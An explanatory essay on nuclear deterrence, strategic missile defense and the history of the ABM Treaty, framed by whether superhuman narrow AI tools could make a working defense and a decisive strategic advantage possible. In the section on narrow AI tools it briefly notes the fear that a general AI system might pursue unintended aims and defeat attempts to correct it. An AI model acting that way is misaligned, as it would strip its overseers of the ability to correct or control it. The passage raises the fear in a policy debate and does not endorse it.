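# Superhuman defensive AI and the case against strategic defense

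## What are nuclear deterrence, strategic defense and narrow AI tools?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading other states from attacking by keeping nuclear weapons ready to retaliate. Strategic defense is the effort to protect a country against a large-scale attack, for example by shooting down missiles, sheltering people or keeping intruders out of military networks. American and Soviet leaders came to see a strong defense as a danger, and in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which kept each country almost undefended against the other's missiles. Neither side knew how to stop a large attack at the time anyway. Artificial intelligence that outperforms people at engineering, interpreting sensor data or finding flaws in software could make such a defense possible.

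### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return, while deterrence by denial prevents it by making it unlikely to succeed. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in 1960 (Rushby, 2025, *An introduction to deterrence by denial*). Snyder had armies in mind. Troops who can hold a border deter an invasion by denial, while a threat to bomb the invader's cities deters it by punishment, even if the border is undefended.

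Several theorists Rushby surveys consider denial more dependable than punishment. One of them, Lawrence Freedman, reasons that if deterrence fails, a state with a working defense still controls what happens next, while a state that relies on punishment can only keep inflicting pain and hope that the attacker gives up.

Nuclear weapons upset that ranking. An air defense that stops nine bombers in ten would be superb in a conventional war, but if the tenth carried a hydrogen bomb, letting it through would be a catastrophe. The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls saw the problem in 1940, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. They warned in a memorandum that no shelter would work on a large scale and that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb." Nuclear Policy 101's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a lecture from an online course, reproduces part of the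 memorandum.

After Hiroshima, many American scientists compared two nuclear powers to two machine gunners in a small room, where whoever fires first wins. Bernard Brodie, an analyst at Yale, agreed that no effective defense existed but denied that the aggressor would win. He argued that if the aggressor had to expect retaliation, no victory would be worth the destruction it would suffer. He concluded that the first task of American security was to guarantee that the country could still hit back after an attack.

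### The ability to strike second

Strategists now call this second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A country can have nuclear weapons without having this capability. In 1941 the US Army had a fleet of B-17 bombers in the Philippines, which it hoped would make Japan hesitate. The crews parked them wing tip to wing tip so that they could take off quickly, but this made them an inviting target, and Japanese aircraft wrecked them on the ground. Nuclear Policy 101 uses this example to show that a threat to retaliate is unlikely to deter an enemy that can destroy the retaliatory force first.

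*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) quantified the same point. Albert Wohlstetter worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. A journalist had written that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles, only a madman would attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, which assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the United States spread the bombers over ten sites with extremely strong shelters, each would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it.

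A retaliatory force, in Wohlstetter's account, has six hurdles to clear:

1. It must run steadily in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The weapons must reach enemy territory.
5. They must get past the enemy's active defenses, which in 1958 meant fighters and surface-to-air missiles.
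6. They must destroy their targets even if the enemy has sheltered, dispersed or evacuated them.

A force must clear all six hurdles to deter an attack. An opponent's surprise attacks make the second hurdle harder to clear, its cyberattacks mainly the third, and its interceptors and shelters the last two.

States get over the second hurdle by basing their weapons in different ways. Submarines survive by hiding. The United States has 14 that carry ballistic missiles, and about 12 are operational at a time, with around 1,000 warheads between them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained that these submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar almost completely, the ocean is noisy and distorts sound, and designers make the propellers and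 machinery as quiet as they can. Nuclear submarines have even collided because they could not detect each other. An attacker would have to find every submarine at sea at the same moment. A single submarine with 20 missiles would carry about 90 warheads, based on the 2022 treaty count's average of four or five per missile.

The positions of missile silos are known, so the missiles in them rely on concrete, steel and numbers for protection. The United States deploys 400 Minuteman III missiles, each with one warhead, and keeps 450 silos for them in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. To disarm the country, an attacker would have to use warheads on all of these silos, which is the main argument that the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* makes for keeping them. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Kadlec (2026), speaking for the US defense department, said that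 the silos present an "impossibly high bar" for a comprehensive attack on American nuclear forces. This claim is more convincing for China than for Russia. An attacker using two warheads per silo would need 900. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate China's entire arsenal at about 620 warheads and cite a US commander who credits Russia with 2,600 for its strategic forces alone.

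Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. Crews can drive them between hiding places, use tunnels, bridges and netting as cover, and move at night or under cloud. The United States has no truck-mounted nuclear missiles, which Winter-Levy attributes to how the public would react to nuclear weapons on the highway. In 1958 Wohlstetter foresaw the same problem with truck caravans on European roads, which could meet his second requirement, surviving an attack, but would struggle with his first, stable operation in peacetime.

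Bombers are the easiest of these weapons to destroy on the ground, but governments can move them forward in a crisis as a visible warning. The United States has 20 B-2s and 74 B-52s, which can also carry conventional weapons. Unlike ballistic missiles, bombers face ordinary air defenses. Most countries with large arsenals base their weapons in several ways so that a breakthrough against one leaves the others intact, but Britain relies on submarines alone.

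When two rivals both have a secure second strike, they are in a state of mutual vulnerability, in which each can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. This limits what a strong state can demand from a weaker one. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is some fifteen times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters Russia regards as vital, because pressing too hard risks nuclear war. Rivals still make threats and fight proxy wars, but a nuclear-armed state need not fear that a rival will simply impose its will, as long as its second strike holds.

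### Counterforce, damage limitation and stability

A state that wants to escape this condition can try a counterforce strike, which is an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command, meant to prevent or weaken retaliation. Strategists call one that destroys the whole arsenal a "splendid first strike." Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, named two other ways to defeat a second strike. A state could disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever the opponent launches. Disabling the networks may not be enough. British submarine commanders, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

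Damage limitation is the broader aim of reducing the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war, by striking enemy weapons, intercepting them or sheltering people. These measures reinforce one another, because every missile destroyed in its silo leaves one fewer to intercept. During the Cold War, Air Force general Glenn Kent worked for most of a year comparing them for the Pentagon. His study, which he describes in *Thinking About America’s Defense*, found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American damage-limiting effort with a larger attack, and for less money than the United States had spent. The finding helped turn American policy toward a secure second strike, but it depends on the relative costs of attack and defense, which can change.

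Analysts consider two kinds of stability when judging whether a weapon or a defense makes war more likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) treats them as the two halves of "strategic stability." First-strike stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that what one side builds does not drive the other to enlarge its forces. One can exist without the other. For example, a modest missile shield might not tempt either side to strike first but still lead a cautious rival to order another hundred missiles.

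First-strike stability depends as much on what leaders believe as on hardware. A government that thinks its missiles may not survive an enemy's first strike has a reason to launch them first, even if it never wanted a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on how militaries may adopt AI, argues that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems. The article presents this as theory, since there is little evidence yet on how states will use AI in those systems.

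### Four kinds of defense

People use the word "defense" for activities that have little in common technically and that affect an opponent in different ways.

Most writers on nuclear strategy use "strategic defense" to mean intercepting long-range missiles. The defender has to detect a launch, track objects that move through space at about twenty times the speed of sound, predict where they are going and hit them, all within roughly half an hour. The attacker can release decoys alongside the warheads, so the defender must also tell real warheads from decoys and debris, a task called discrimination. Analysts call the warheads that get through leakage. Against 1,000 warheads, a defense that stops 95 percent lets 50 through. An area defense tries to protect a whole territory, including its cities and population, while a point defense protects a small target such as a missile field or a command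 post. Golden Dome, the shield proposed by the second Trump administration, is meant to cover the American homeland.

Air defense deals with shorter-range missiles, rockets, aircraft and drones. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down small rockets, is the best-known example. Winter-Levy warns against concluding from its success that a continent can be defended, which is vastly harder than protecting small areas of a small country. The damage from a miss is also greater, because a nuclear warhead may destroy a city, while a conventional rocket may destroy a house.

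Cyber defense protects computer networks from intrusion and sabotage. It includes finding and repairing software flaws, watching for intruders and keeping spare systems that do not share the same weaknesses. The American nuclear command network alone consists of more than 150 systems. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, two scholars of cyber conflict whom Rushby cites, argue that punishment works poorly against cyberattacks and favor denial instead. Good cyber defense can also make a state's own retaliation more certain by keeping the launch order from being lost, which is the danger at Wohlstetter's third hurdle.

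Civil defense reduces the harm from weapons that arrive, through shelters, evacuation and the dispersal of people and industry. It also affects deterrence, which depends on how much damage an attack would do. Wohlstetter thought that a quite modest program could keep the damage from ten bombs on cities within tolerable limits, in which case a threat to deliver ten bombs would be a much weaker deterrent.

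### Narrow AI tools

A narrow AI tool is an AI system that may exceed human ability in one domain but lacks general ability or independent goals. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is an example. A military counterpart would be software that sorts warheads from decoys better than any radar operator and does nothing else. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly distinguishes algorithms built for a specific task from artificial general intelligence, which could follow broad instructions and design new algorithms to solve new problems. A general superhuman system would also outdo people at nearly everything, including planning, persuasion and building more AI.

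Some people would ban general superhuman systems but permit narrow tools. They fear that a general system might pursue aims its makers never intended and be able to defeat any attempt to correct it. A tool that only reads radar returns has no such aims and will not resist being switched off, and its users can check its answers against known cases. Tools could still provide much of what people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines and more secure software, which makes a ban on general systems easier to accept. The boundary between tools and general systems may be hard to enforce, since a collection of tools can come to do much of what a general system does. Even so, a defensive tool looks like the safest exception to a ban, and some proposals would write such exceptions into a treaty.

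AI can help design a defense, for instance by finding a lighter material for an interceptor, or help operate it, such as by predicting a missile's path from many sensors at once. It can also make the defense cheaper to build, which matters because Kent's finding depended on cost.

The argument for narrow AI tools addresses only the danger of a machine with its own aims. A missile shield has no aims, but it would serve those of the government that owns it. If that government could stop nearly every warhead, its rivals could no longer limit its demands by threatening to retaliate. It might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Its own citizens would be far less likely to die in a nuclear war, but it is unclear whether everyone would be safer.

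## Why did the superpowers agree to leave their cities undefended?

In late 1966 President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to build a missile defense for American cities. The Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow, China had just tested a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles, and Congress had voted about $168 million more for missile defense than the administration had requested. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start building at once. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara advised against it, and his reasoning later became the American case for the ABM Treaty.

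### McNamara's case against defending cities

The proposed system, Nike-X, would have fired long-range Spartan interceptors at warheads in space and fast, short-range Sprints at any that reached the atmosphere. Both carried nuclear explosives. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* listed several technical problems. Nobody knew how many nuclear explosions high above the United States would blind the radars, for example, and engineers could simulate a large attack only on computers. But McNamara's main objection applied even if the system worked.

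McNamara believed American security depended on "assured destruction," his term for a second-strike capability of a specified size. His *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) put that size at 400 one-megaton weapons, enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each.

McNamara assumed that Soviet leaders wanted the same ability and would pay to keep it. He estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976. The estimates depended on who struck first, how many cities had their own interceptors and whether the Soviet Union had built more missiles in response to the defense.

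| American defense | Deaths if the Soviet Union strikes first (millions) | Deaths if the United States strikes first and the Soviet Union retaliates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 |
| 25 cities, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
| 50 cities, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| 25 cities, after a Soviet response | 90 | 75 |
| 50 cities, after a Soviet response | 75 | 70 |

Soviet planners would have cared most about the last column. With 50 cities defended and no Soviet response, the United States could start a nuclear war and lose 5 million people instead of 80 million. McNamara thought no Soviet government would accept this. He projected that it would add 200 mobile missiles to offset the smaller defense or 650 to offset the larger one, and that an American first strike would again lead to at least 70 million American deaths. The smaller defense would cost about $10 billion and the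 larger about $20 billion. McNamara expected the bill to reach $40 billion over ten years, partly because residents of the undefended cities would demand protection too.

The cost to the Soviet Union of offsetting an American defense depended on how many American deaths its leaders thought they had to threaten. If 22 million seemed enough, they would spend $1 for every $4 the United States spent on defense. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. When McNamara and the Joint Chiefs met Johnson in Austin that December, McNamara said that Soviet planners would want to restore something like 80 million, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966). By his own figures, offsetting the defense would have cost more than building it, so his forecast of a Soviet response depended more on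 Soviet determination than on cheap missiles.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for Nike-X at the same meeting. He doubted anyone could predict the Soviet response, and thought any response would divert Soviet money from other uses. He estimated that the system might save 30 to 50 million lives. He also called deterrence a state of mind and said a defense would strengthen it whatever the Soviets did. Johnson asked whether the country would be better off if the Soviets did not respond. McNamara agreed that it would, but he found it "inconceivable" that they would not respond.

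The best evidence for McNamara's forecast came from his own department, which was developing missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets to get past the interceptors around Moscow. McNamara conceded in Austin that the United States had overreacted.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was willing to accept a thin defense against a small Chinese attack, an accidental launch or blackmail with a few missiles. He also saw a use for interceptors around missile silos, which affect a rival differently from interceptors around cities. In September 1967 he announced a thin system to defend against China. In the same speech, summarized in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy system would lead the Soviets to "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage." A RAND analyst quoted in Time's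 *The Missing Card* thought the thin system was mainly useful as leverage in negotiations.

### Why Soviet leaders first objected and then agreed

Soviet engineers had shot down a ballistic missile in a test as early as 1961, and the leadership saw nothing wrong with building on that success. In *On Libya Antimissile defense*, a set of excerpts from his memoirs, the diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2023) recalls that the leadership's position was "naively simple: defense is good, offense is evil."

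According to the official American summary of the June 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Premier Alexei Kosygin said that offensive weapons were the main cause of tension. He also said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had described them as cheaper than defensive ones. The summary does not include the remark Kosygin is often said to have made to McNamara there, that defense is moral and offense immoral.

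Kosygin had made the moral objection more fully in London that February. He asked his British hosts what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way," according to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He said that countries could live in peace if they could all perfect their defenses, and that if they gave up defenses, the money saved would go into offensive weapons. But he also said he fully understood how one side's defenses stimulate the other side's offense.

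Kosygin accepted much of McNamara's reasoning but rejected a deal that limited interceptors but not offensive missiles. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Johnson assured him at Glassboro that the United States wanted to discuss both, but Kosygin saw little prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Some Soviet officials had reached McNamara's conclusion before Glassboro. Kirill Novikov, who headed a division of the Foreign Ministry, believed that the country could not build an effective nationwide defense and that trying would only provoke a larger American missile force. Around the beginning of 1966 he had his subordinate Timerbaev ask the foreign minister for a review of the question, and the minister quickly agreed. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the main advocates of Soviet missile defense, then called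 Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times to ask how anyone could forbid defense. In March 1966 Moscow nevertheless told its ambassador in Washington to explore an agreement covering both offensive and defensive weapons.

In an interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara later said that the Americans had "proved" to the Soviets that limits on offensive weapons could not last without limits on defenses, because a country facing a new defense must add missiles or lose its deterrent. Engineering problems probably mattered at least as much as this argument. *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship* (Baklitskiy, Cameron and Pifer, 2021) describes two Soviet projects for defending the whole country. The government suspended one after Nikita Khrushchev, its main supporter, fell from power in 1964. It canceled the other in 1967, the year of Glassboro, because Soviet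 radars and computers were not good enough. By the time formal talks began in late 1969, delayed by the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Soviet officials had largely given up on defending anything beyond Moscow.

The Office of the Historian notes in its summary of the debate that American officials broadly agreed their system could not fully protect the country from an all-out Soviet attack. Each government therefore gave up a defense it did not know how to build, which makes the treaty weak evidence that a state would give up a defense that worked.

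### The terms of the treaty and its end

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. In Article I, each country promised not to build a nationwide missile defense or lay the groundwork for one (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972).

Article III allowed two exceptions. Each country could defend one area around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. Neither area's radius could exceed 150 kilometers.

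Article V barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. Without these bans, a country could have turned a small permitted system into a large one much faster. Other provisions dealt with radars and future technologies.

A protocol signed in 1974 cut the number of areas each country could defend from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota. The American site became operational in 1975 with 30 Spartan and 70 Sprint interceptors, but Congress would not pay for it, and the army shut it down in February 1976. Even 100 interceptors would have made little difference, since each side already had thousands of warheads on long-range missiles.

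Article XV let either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. Within days, builders broke ground on a missile defense site in Alaska, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The reasoning behind the treaty continued to influence American policy. *Missile Defense Reimagined* (Deaile, 2026) says that the United States has kept its interceptors few, and made this public, to avoid threatening Russia's and China's ability to retaliate.

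### The argument step by step

The treaty's preamble says that limits on missile defenses would help to curb the arms race and make nuclear war less likely. The argument behind these two claims has five premises:

1. A state will not start a nuclear war if it expects unacceptable damage in return.
2. The damage it can expect depends on how many enemy weapons survive its first strike and then get past its defenses.
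3. A defense too weak to stop a full attack may still stop most of the weapons that survive a first strike.
4. Governments cannot be sure of a rival's intentions, so they prepare for what it could do.
5. A state that doubts its ability to retaliate can restore it by adding offensive weapons or protecting them better.

The first four premises imply that a strong defense weakens first-strike stability in a crisis. The defended state has less to fear from retaliation if it attacks first, and its rival has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. Baklitskiy and his coauthors see similar pressures when both sides have defenses.

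The fifth premise is that an arms race follows. The rival will build more weapons until it can retaliate again, so both states spend more and neither becomes safer.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters who strikes first. Suppose one country has a shield that can stop 100 warheads and its rival has 1,000 warheads. If the rival attacks with its whole force, 900 get through, and the shield makes almost no difference. But if the shielded country strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the rival's force, the shield can stop all 100 remaining warheads. In a crisis, the rival's leaders would know that they could land 900 warheads by firing now but might land none if they waited. Without the shield, they could wait and still land 100, which is probably enough to deter a first strike.

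The rival can respond by building more weapons, but the number it needs depends on what share of them would survive a first strike. If the new warheads are as vulnerable as the old ones, it must add 1,000 to get 100 past the shield after such a strike. If it can put them on submarines that nobody can find, it needs to add only 100.

The example also depends on a very successful first strike. If the strike destroyed 80 percent of the force instead of 90, 200 warheads would survive and 100 would get through. McNamara examined a similar strike on the United States. He imagined a Soviet buildup worse than American intelligence expected, in which a first strike in 1974 left only 90 of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles to face a large Soviet defense. American submarines would still have survived, and he had already approved a new missile for them.

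### Is it wrong to leave people undefended?

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute think tank, popularized the mocking acronym MAD for mutual assured destruction. He thought a government's first duty was to protect its citizens, and that it was immoral to leave them exposed on purpose while planning to kill millions of foreign civilians if deterrence failed. He wanted both superpowers to shift spending from offense to defense, which was close to what Kosygin had told the British.

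Herman Kahn, who cofounded the institute, was more concerned with prudence. He argued that deterrence might fail however carefully governments managed it, and that a war killing 10 million people would be very different from one killing 100 million, although both would be catastrophes. A country that could not survive a nuclear war would also struggle to convince anyone that it would risk one for its allies.

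McNamara's recollections support Kahn's concern. He told his interviewer that the United States and the Soviet Union had come very close to war three times while he was in office. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the CIA reported that Cuba had no nuclear warheads, when it had about 162. If Khrushchev had not backed down, McNamara said, most of President Kennedy's advisers would have recommended an attack, which would almost certainly have met a nuclear response.

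McNamara told Wheeler in 1966 that Soviet countermeasures would cancel the lives saved by a defense, but his figures do not quite support this. Even after a Soviet response, defending 50 cities would have cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 75 million. Saving 25 million lives is a strong argument for defense, unless the defense also makes war more likely. On these figures, the expected number of American deaths falls as long as the defense raises the chance of war by less than a third. Neither McNamara nor his critics could measure that chance, so the moral objection does not refute the five premises, but it makes the case against defense depend on how much defense raises the risk of war.

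Keith Payne, a founder of the pro-missile-defense National Institute for Public Policy, disputes that the threat of retaliation will reliably prevent war. In *The Great American Gamble* (2008), he argues that American policy staked the country's survival on opponents reasoning as American theorists expected. His colleague David Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, finds it ironic that people came to think the morally superior way to prevent nuclear war was to make it as destructive as possible. He adds that the United States has avoided deliberately targeting cities since the mid-1970s, and cites orders from presidents of both parties.

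Trachtenberg's point about targeting corrects a common mistake, but the superpowers were still vulnerable to each other. Retaliation against hundreds of military targets, many of them near cities, could kill millions of people. A leader deciding whether to attack would have to consider those deaths, whatever the intended targets were. Payne's objection is harder to answer, because decades without a nuclear war cannot prove that deterrence will work on every future leader.

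### Accidents and leaders who cannot be deterred

In *The ABM Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation report published four years before the treaty ended, Spring (1998) argued that the treaty left Americans exposed to accidental or unauthorized launches from Russia or China and to missiles held by "rogue states."

The threat of retaliation cannot prevent an accidental launch, because nobody has decided to attack. McNamara agreed that even a thin defense would protect very well against one, although he did not think this alone justified the cost. The treaty permitted enough interceptors to stop a stray missile, but only around one site, so a legal system could not cover the whole country. This is a sound objection to leaving cities undefended, and the best argument for a small national defense, which would stop only a few warheads from a force of 1,000.

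A light defense could do much more against a small missile force than against a large one. McNamara calculated that a light version of Nike-X would reduce American deaths from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles from 5 million to zero. *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967), a record of advice to Johnson, argued that the country did not need such a defense, partly because American forces could destroy China's first missiles before launch. To Beijing, that ability combined with a thin American shield would have looked much like the shield in the example. A defense sized for accidents can therefore preserve mutual vulnerability with Russia while ending it with China.

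Some critics doubted that the Soviet leadership could be deterred at all. When the Air Force chief, General John McConnell, told the Austin meeting that the Soviets understood only force, McNamara answered that this was why the United States had to keep its ability to retaliate. The threat of retaliation can deter a ruthless leader who wants to survive, but not one who doesn't care about survival or has lost control of the weapons. A thin shield might save several cities if such a leader had ten missiles, but against 1,000 warheads only a nearly perfect shield would help much, and building one would alarm every other nuclear state.

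### Did the treaty restrain offensive weapons?

Spring also argued that the treaty had failed in its stated purpose of limiting offensive arsenals. His claim fits the record for nearly two decades. By 1990 the United States had 8,210 warheads on its long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 9,416, by the counting rules of a later treaty that Baklitskiy and his coauthors cite. An agreement signed alongside the ABM Treaty had frozen the number of missile launchers, but both countries then put more warheads on each missile. Kosygin had been right to doubt that giving up defenses would stop spending on offense. The two governments did not agree to deep cuts until 1991, when they accepted a limit of 4,900 of these warheads each while the ABM Treaty was still in force.

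This record shows that limiting defenses was not enough to stop an arms race. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that a defense gives a rival one more reason to build, because arsenals can also grow for other reasons, such as a wish to destroy the other side's silos. Nobody can know how many warheads the two countries would have built if both had also been expanding their defenses.

The premise most likely to change with technology is that a threatened state can restore its ability to retaliate. In McNamara's time the Soviet Union could do so by building more missiles, making them mobile or sending them to sea. If interceptors became very cheap, or if an attacker could find the submarines, these responses might no longer work. The threatened state might then stop trying to keep up, which would end the arms race, but it would have even more reason to fire first in a crisis.

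## Does it matter whether a defense protects missiles or people?

In February 1969, a month after Richard Nixon became president, his advisers discussed what a missile defense should protect. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, said it was sound to protect the country's ability to strike second, but not to promise to protect cities. Gerard Smith, who led the arms control agency, called protecting the population "historically a signal of going for first strike," according to the State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*. Many strategists still share their view that defending retaliatory forces strengthens deterrence, while defending the population weakens it.

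### How the test works

Suppose now that both countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles and that a first strike by either would destroy 90 percent of the other's. The country buying the same shield, which can stop 100 warheads, must decide where to put its 100 interceptors.

| Location of the interceptors | Missiles the country has left if its rival strikes first | Enemy warheads that hit its cities if it strikes first |
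|---|---|---|
| None bought | 100 | 100 |
| Around silos | 190 | 100 |
| Around cities | 100 | 0 |

Interceptors around the country's silos nearly double the force it could retaliate with, so its rival gains less by striking first. They don't make the country more tempted to start a war, because its cities are as exposed as before. Interceptors around the cities save none of its missiles, and they leave it with little retaliation to fear if it strikes first.

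A silo defense can also work with much poorer equipment. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969), Nixon said that even the best city defense he had considered would let an all-out attack kill 30 to 40 million Americans. A defense of the deterrent "need not be perfect," he said, because it only had to save enough missiles to make an enemy think twice. He also called a massive city defense "more provocative" because it would make an American first strike more credible.

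The test has a weakness even in this simple case. A country could fire half its missiles in a first strike, keep the rest behind its interceptors, and threaten to fire those too if its rival retaliated. A silo defense would make that threat stronger. But the country's cities would still be open to attack, so it would take a far greater risk than a country with a working city defense.

### From Sentinel to Safeguard

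The thin system against China that McNamara announced in 1967 was called Sentinel. It was meant mainly to protect population centers, with an option to defend missiles against the Soviet Union, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1969* (1973). Ten of its 15 planned locations were major cities. Many residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and critics called the bases "megaton magnets" that would draw Soviet fire. The new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, halted the program in February 1969.

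Nixon announced its replacement, Safeguard, in March. It would have up to 12 sites, starting with two at Minuteman missile fields in Montana and North Dakota. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi 2010), a history based on Nixon's archives, finds that Safeguard differed little from Sentinel technically. It used the same Spartan and Sprint interceptors and the same types of radar, and the full system would still have thinly covered the whole country. Sentinel was to have 672 interceptors and 23 large radars, according to a history by the air defense command NORAD. A White House aide put the full Safeguard system at about 900 interceptors and 19 radars. By these counts, the system Nixon presented as a defense of missiles would have had more interceptors than the one meant for cities.

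Safeguard's supporters disagreed about its purpose. National security adviser Henry Kissinger told Nixon that one group wanted to protect the deterrent and thought any further defense of cities would cause an arms race. Another group saw Safeguard as a first step toward limiting damage from a Soviet attack and expected to propose city defenses later. Soviet planners could not know which group would win. Senator Edmund Muskie warned in the Congressional Record that they would respond to "the assumption of maximum effectiveness," whatever doubts Americans had about the system.

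Not everyone who accepted the test wanted to avoid threatening the Soviet Union. General Wheeler told the February meeting that he would support a defense offering a first-strike capability if it were feasible, "destabilizing or not." Nixon said it wouldn't bother him either. Packard thought that kind of dominance was nearly impossible, so the administration gave up little by ruling it out.

Safeguard was also bad at protecting missiles. Each site depended on one large radar to guide its interceptors, a design inherited from Sentinel, which was meant to stop only a small Chinese attack. Soviet missiles could destroy that radar first and leave the silos defenseless. A Pentagon review projected that with four missile fields defended, 200 to 300 Minutemen would survive an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 warheads, but that 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the system. An Army analysis found that the first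 two sites would save only 20 missiles from an all-out attack.

Pentagon officials wanted to develop a system to defend missile silos, with an improved Sprint interceptor and smaller, cheaper radars. It would have been harder to mistake for a city defense, but one of Kissinger's aides worried that promoting it would give opponents a reason to stop Safeguard.

The Senate split 50 to 50 on Safeguard in August 1969, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. The Army finished only one site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota. It declared the site fully operational on September 28, 1975, and four days later the House voted to deactivate it. Defense officials had testified that a Soviet attack could overwhelm the site, and the ABM Treaty ruled out building others to support it. The National Security Archive calls the deactivation the first time Congress had independently ended a nuclear weapons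 program. Safeguard had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

### Why the treaty allowed a defended capital

The Soviet A-35 system around Moscow is harder to classify because it protected the leaders who would have to order retaliation, but also the country's largest city and its surrounding industry. It used large interceptors with warheads of two to three megatons to destroy incoming missiles above the atmosphere. In March 1970 Laird said that the fourth of eight planned sites was nearly finished, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Nixon’s A.B.M. Case Helped*. The system became operational in 1971.

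The test could justify defending a capital, because missiles in their silos cannot deter anyone if a single warhead can kill everyone with the authority to launch them. A small defense might stop such an attack, or at least delay it long enough for leaders to order a launch.

But the treaty allowed defended capitals mainly because of what each side had already built. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to limit each country to one site around its capital, and the Soviets promptly accepted. The offer made little sense for the United States, which was building defenses at missile fields and had no money for a Washington site. White House staff thought such a site would gain only a few minutes in a large attack. They also expected protests that it would defend politicians but not ordinary people.

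Nixon then proposed that the Soviet Union keep its Moscow system while the United States kept four defended missile fields. Soviet negotiators called this "manifestly inequitable." The two sides agreed that each could defend its capital and one missile field. Congress still would not fund a Washington site, which led to the 1974 protocol's limit of one site each. The protocol also let each country switch its site once between its capital and a missile field.

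The treaty's exception for missile fields fits the test well. Its exception for capitals was tolerable mostly because 100 interceptors could do little against thousands of warheads. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a record of what the negotiators understood the treaty to mean, adds that a country's two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so they could not merge into one regional defense. Baklitskiy and colleagues note that Britain and France, which had far fewer warheads, were much more sensitive than the United States to improvements in the Moscow system.

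### Where the distinction blurs

Radars cause some of the worst problems for the test. The Soviet Hen House early-warning radars helped protect the country's ability to retaliate, so defending them should have been acceptable. But they could also track warheads from far away, which American negotiators said gave them "significant ABM potential." The United States said it would regard any additional surface-to-air missiles around them as inconsistent with an agreement.

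The treaty dealt with this by allowing each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they could warn of an attack but were poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. The negotiators also limited the power of many large radars, using a formula based partly on antenna area. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the location rule with a radar near Krasnoyarsk that faced across a large part of the Soviet Far East. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation.

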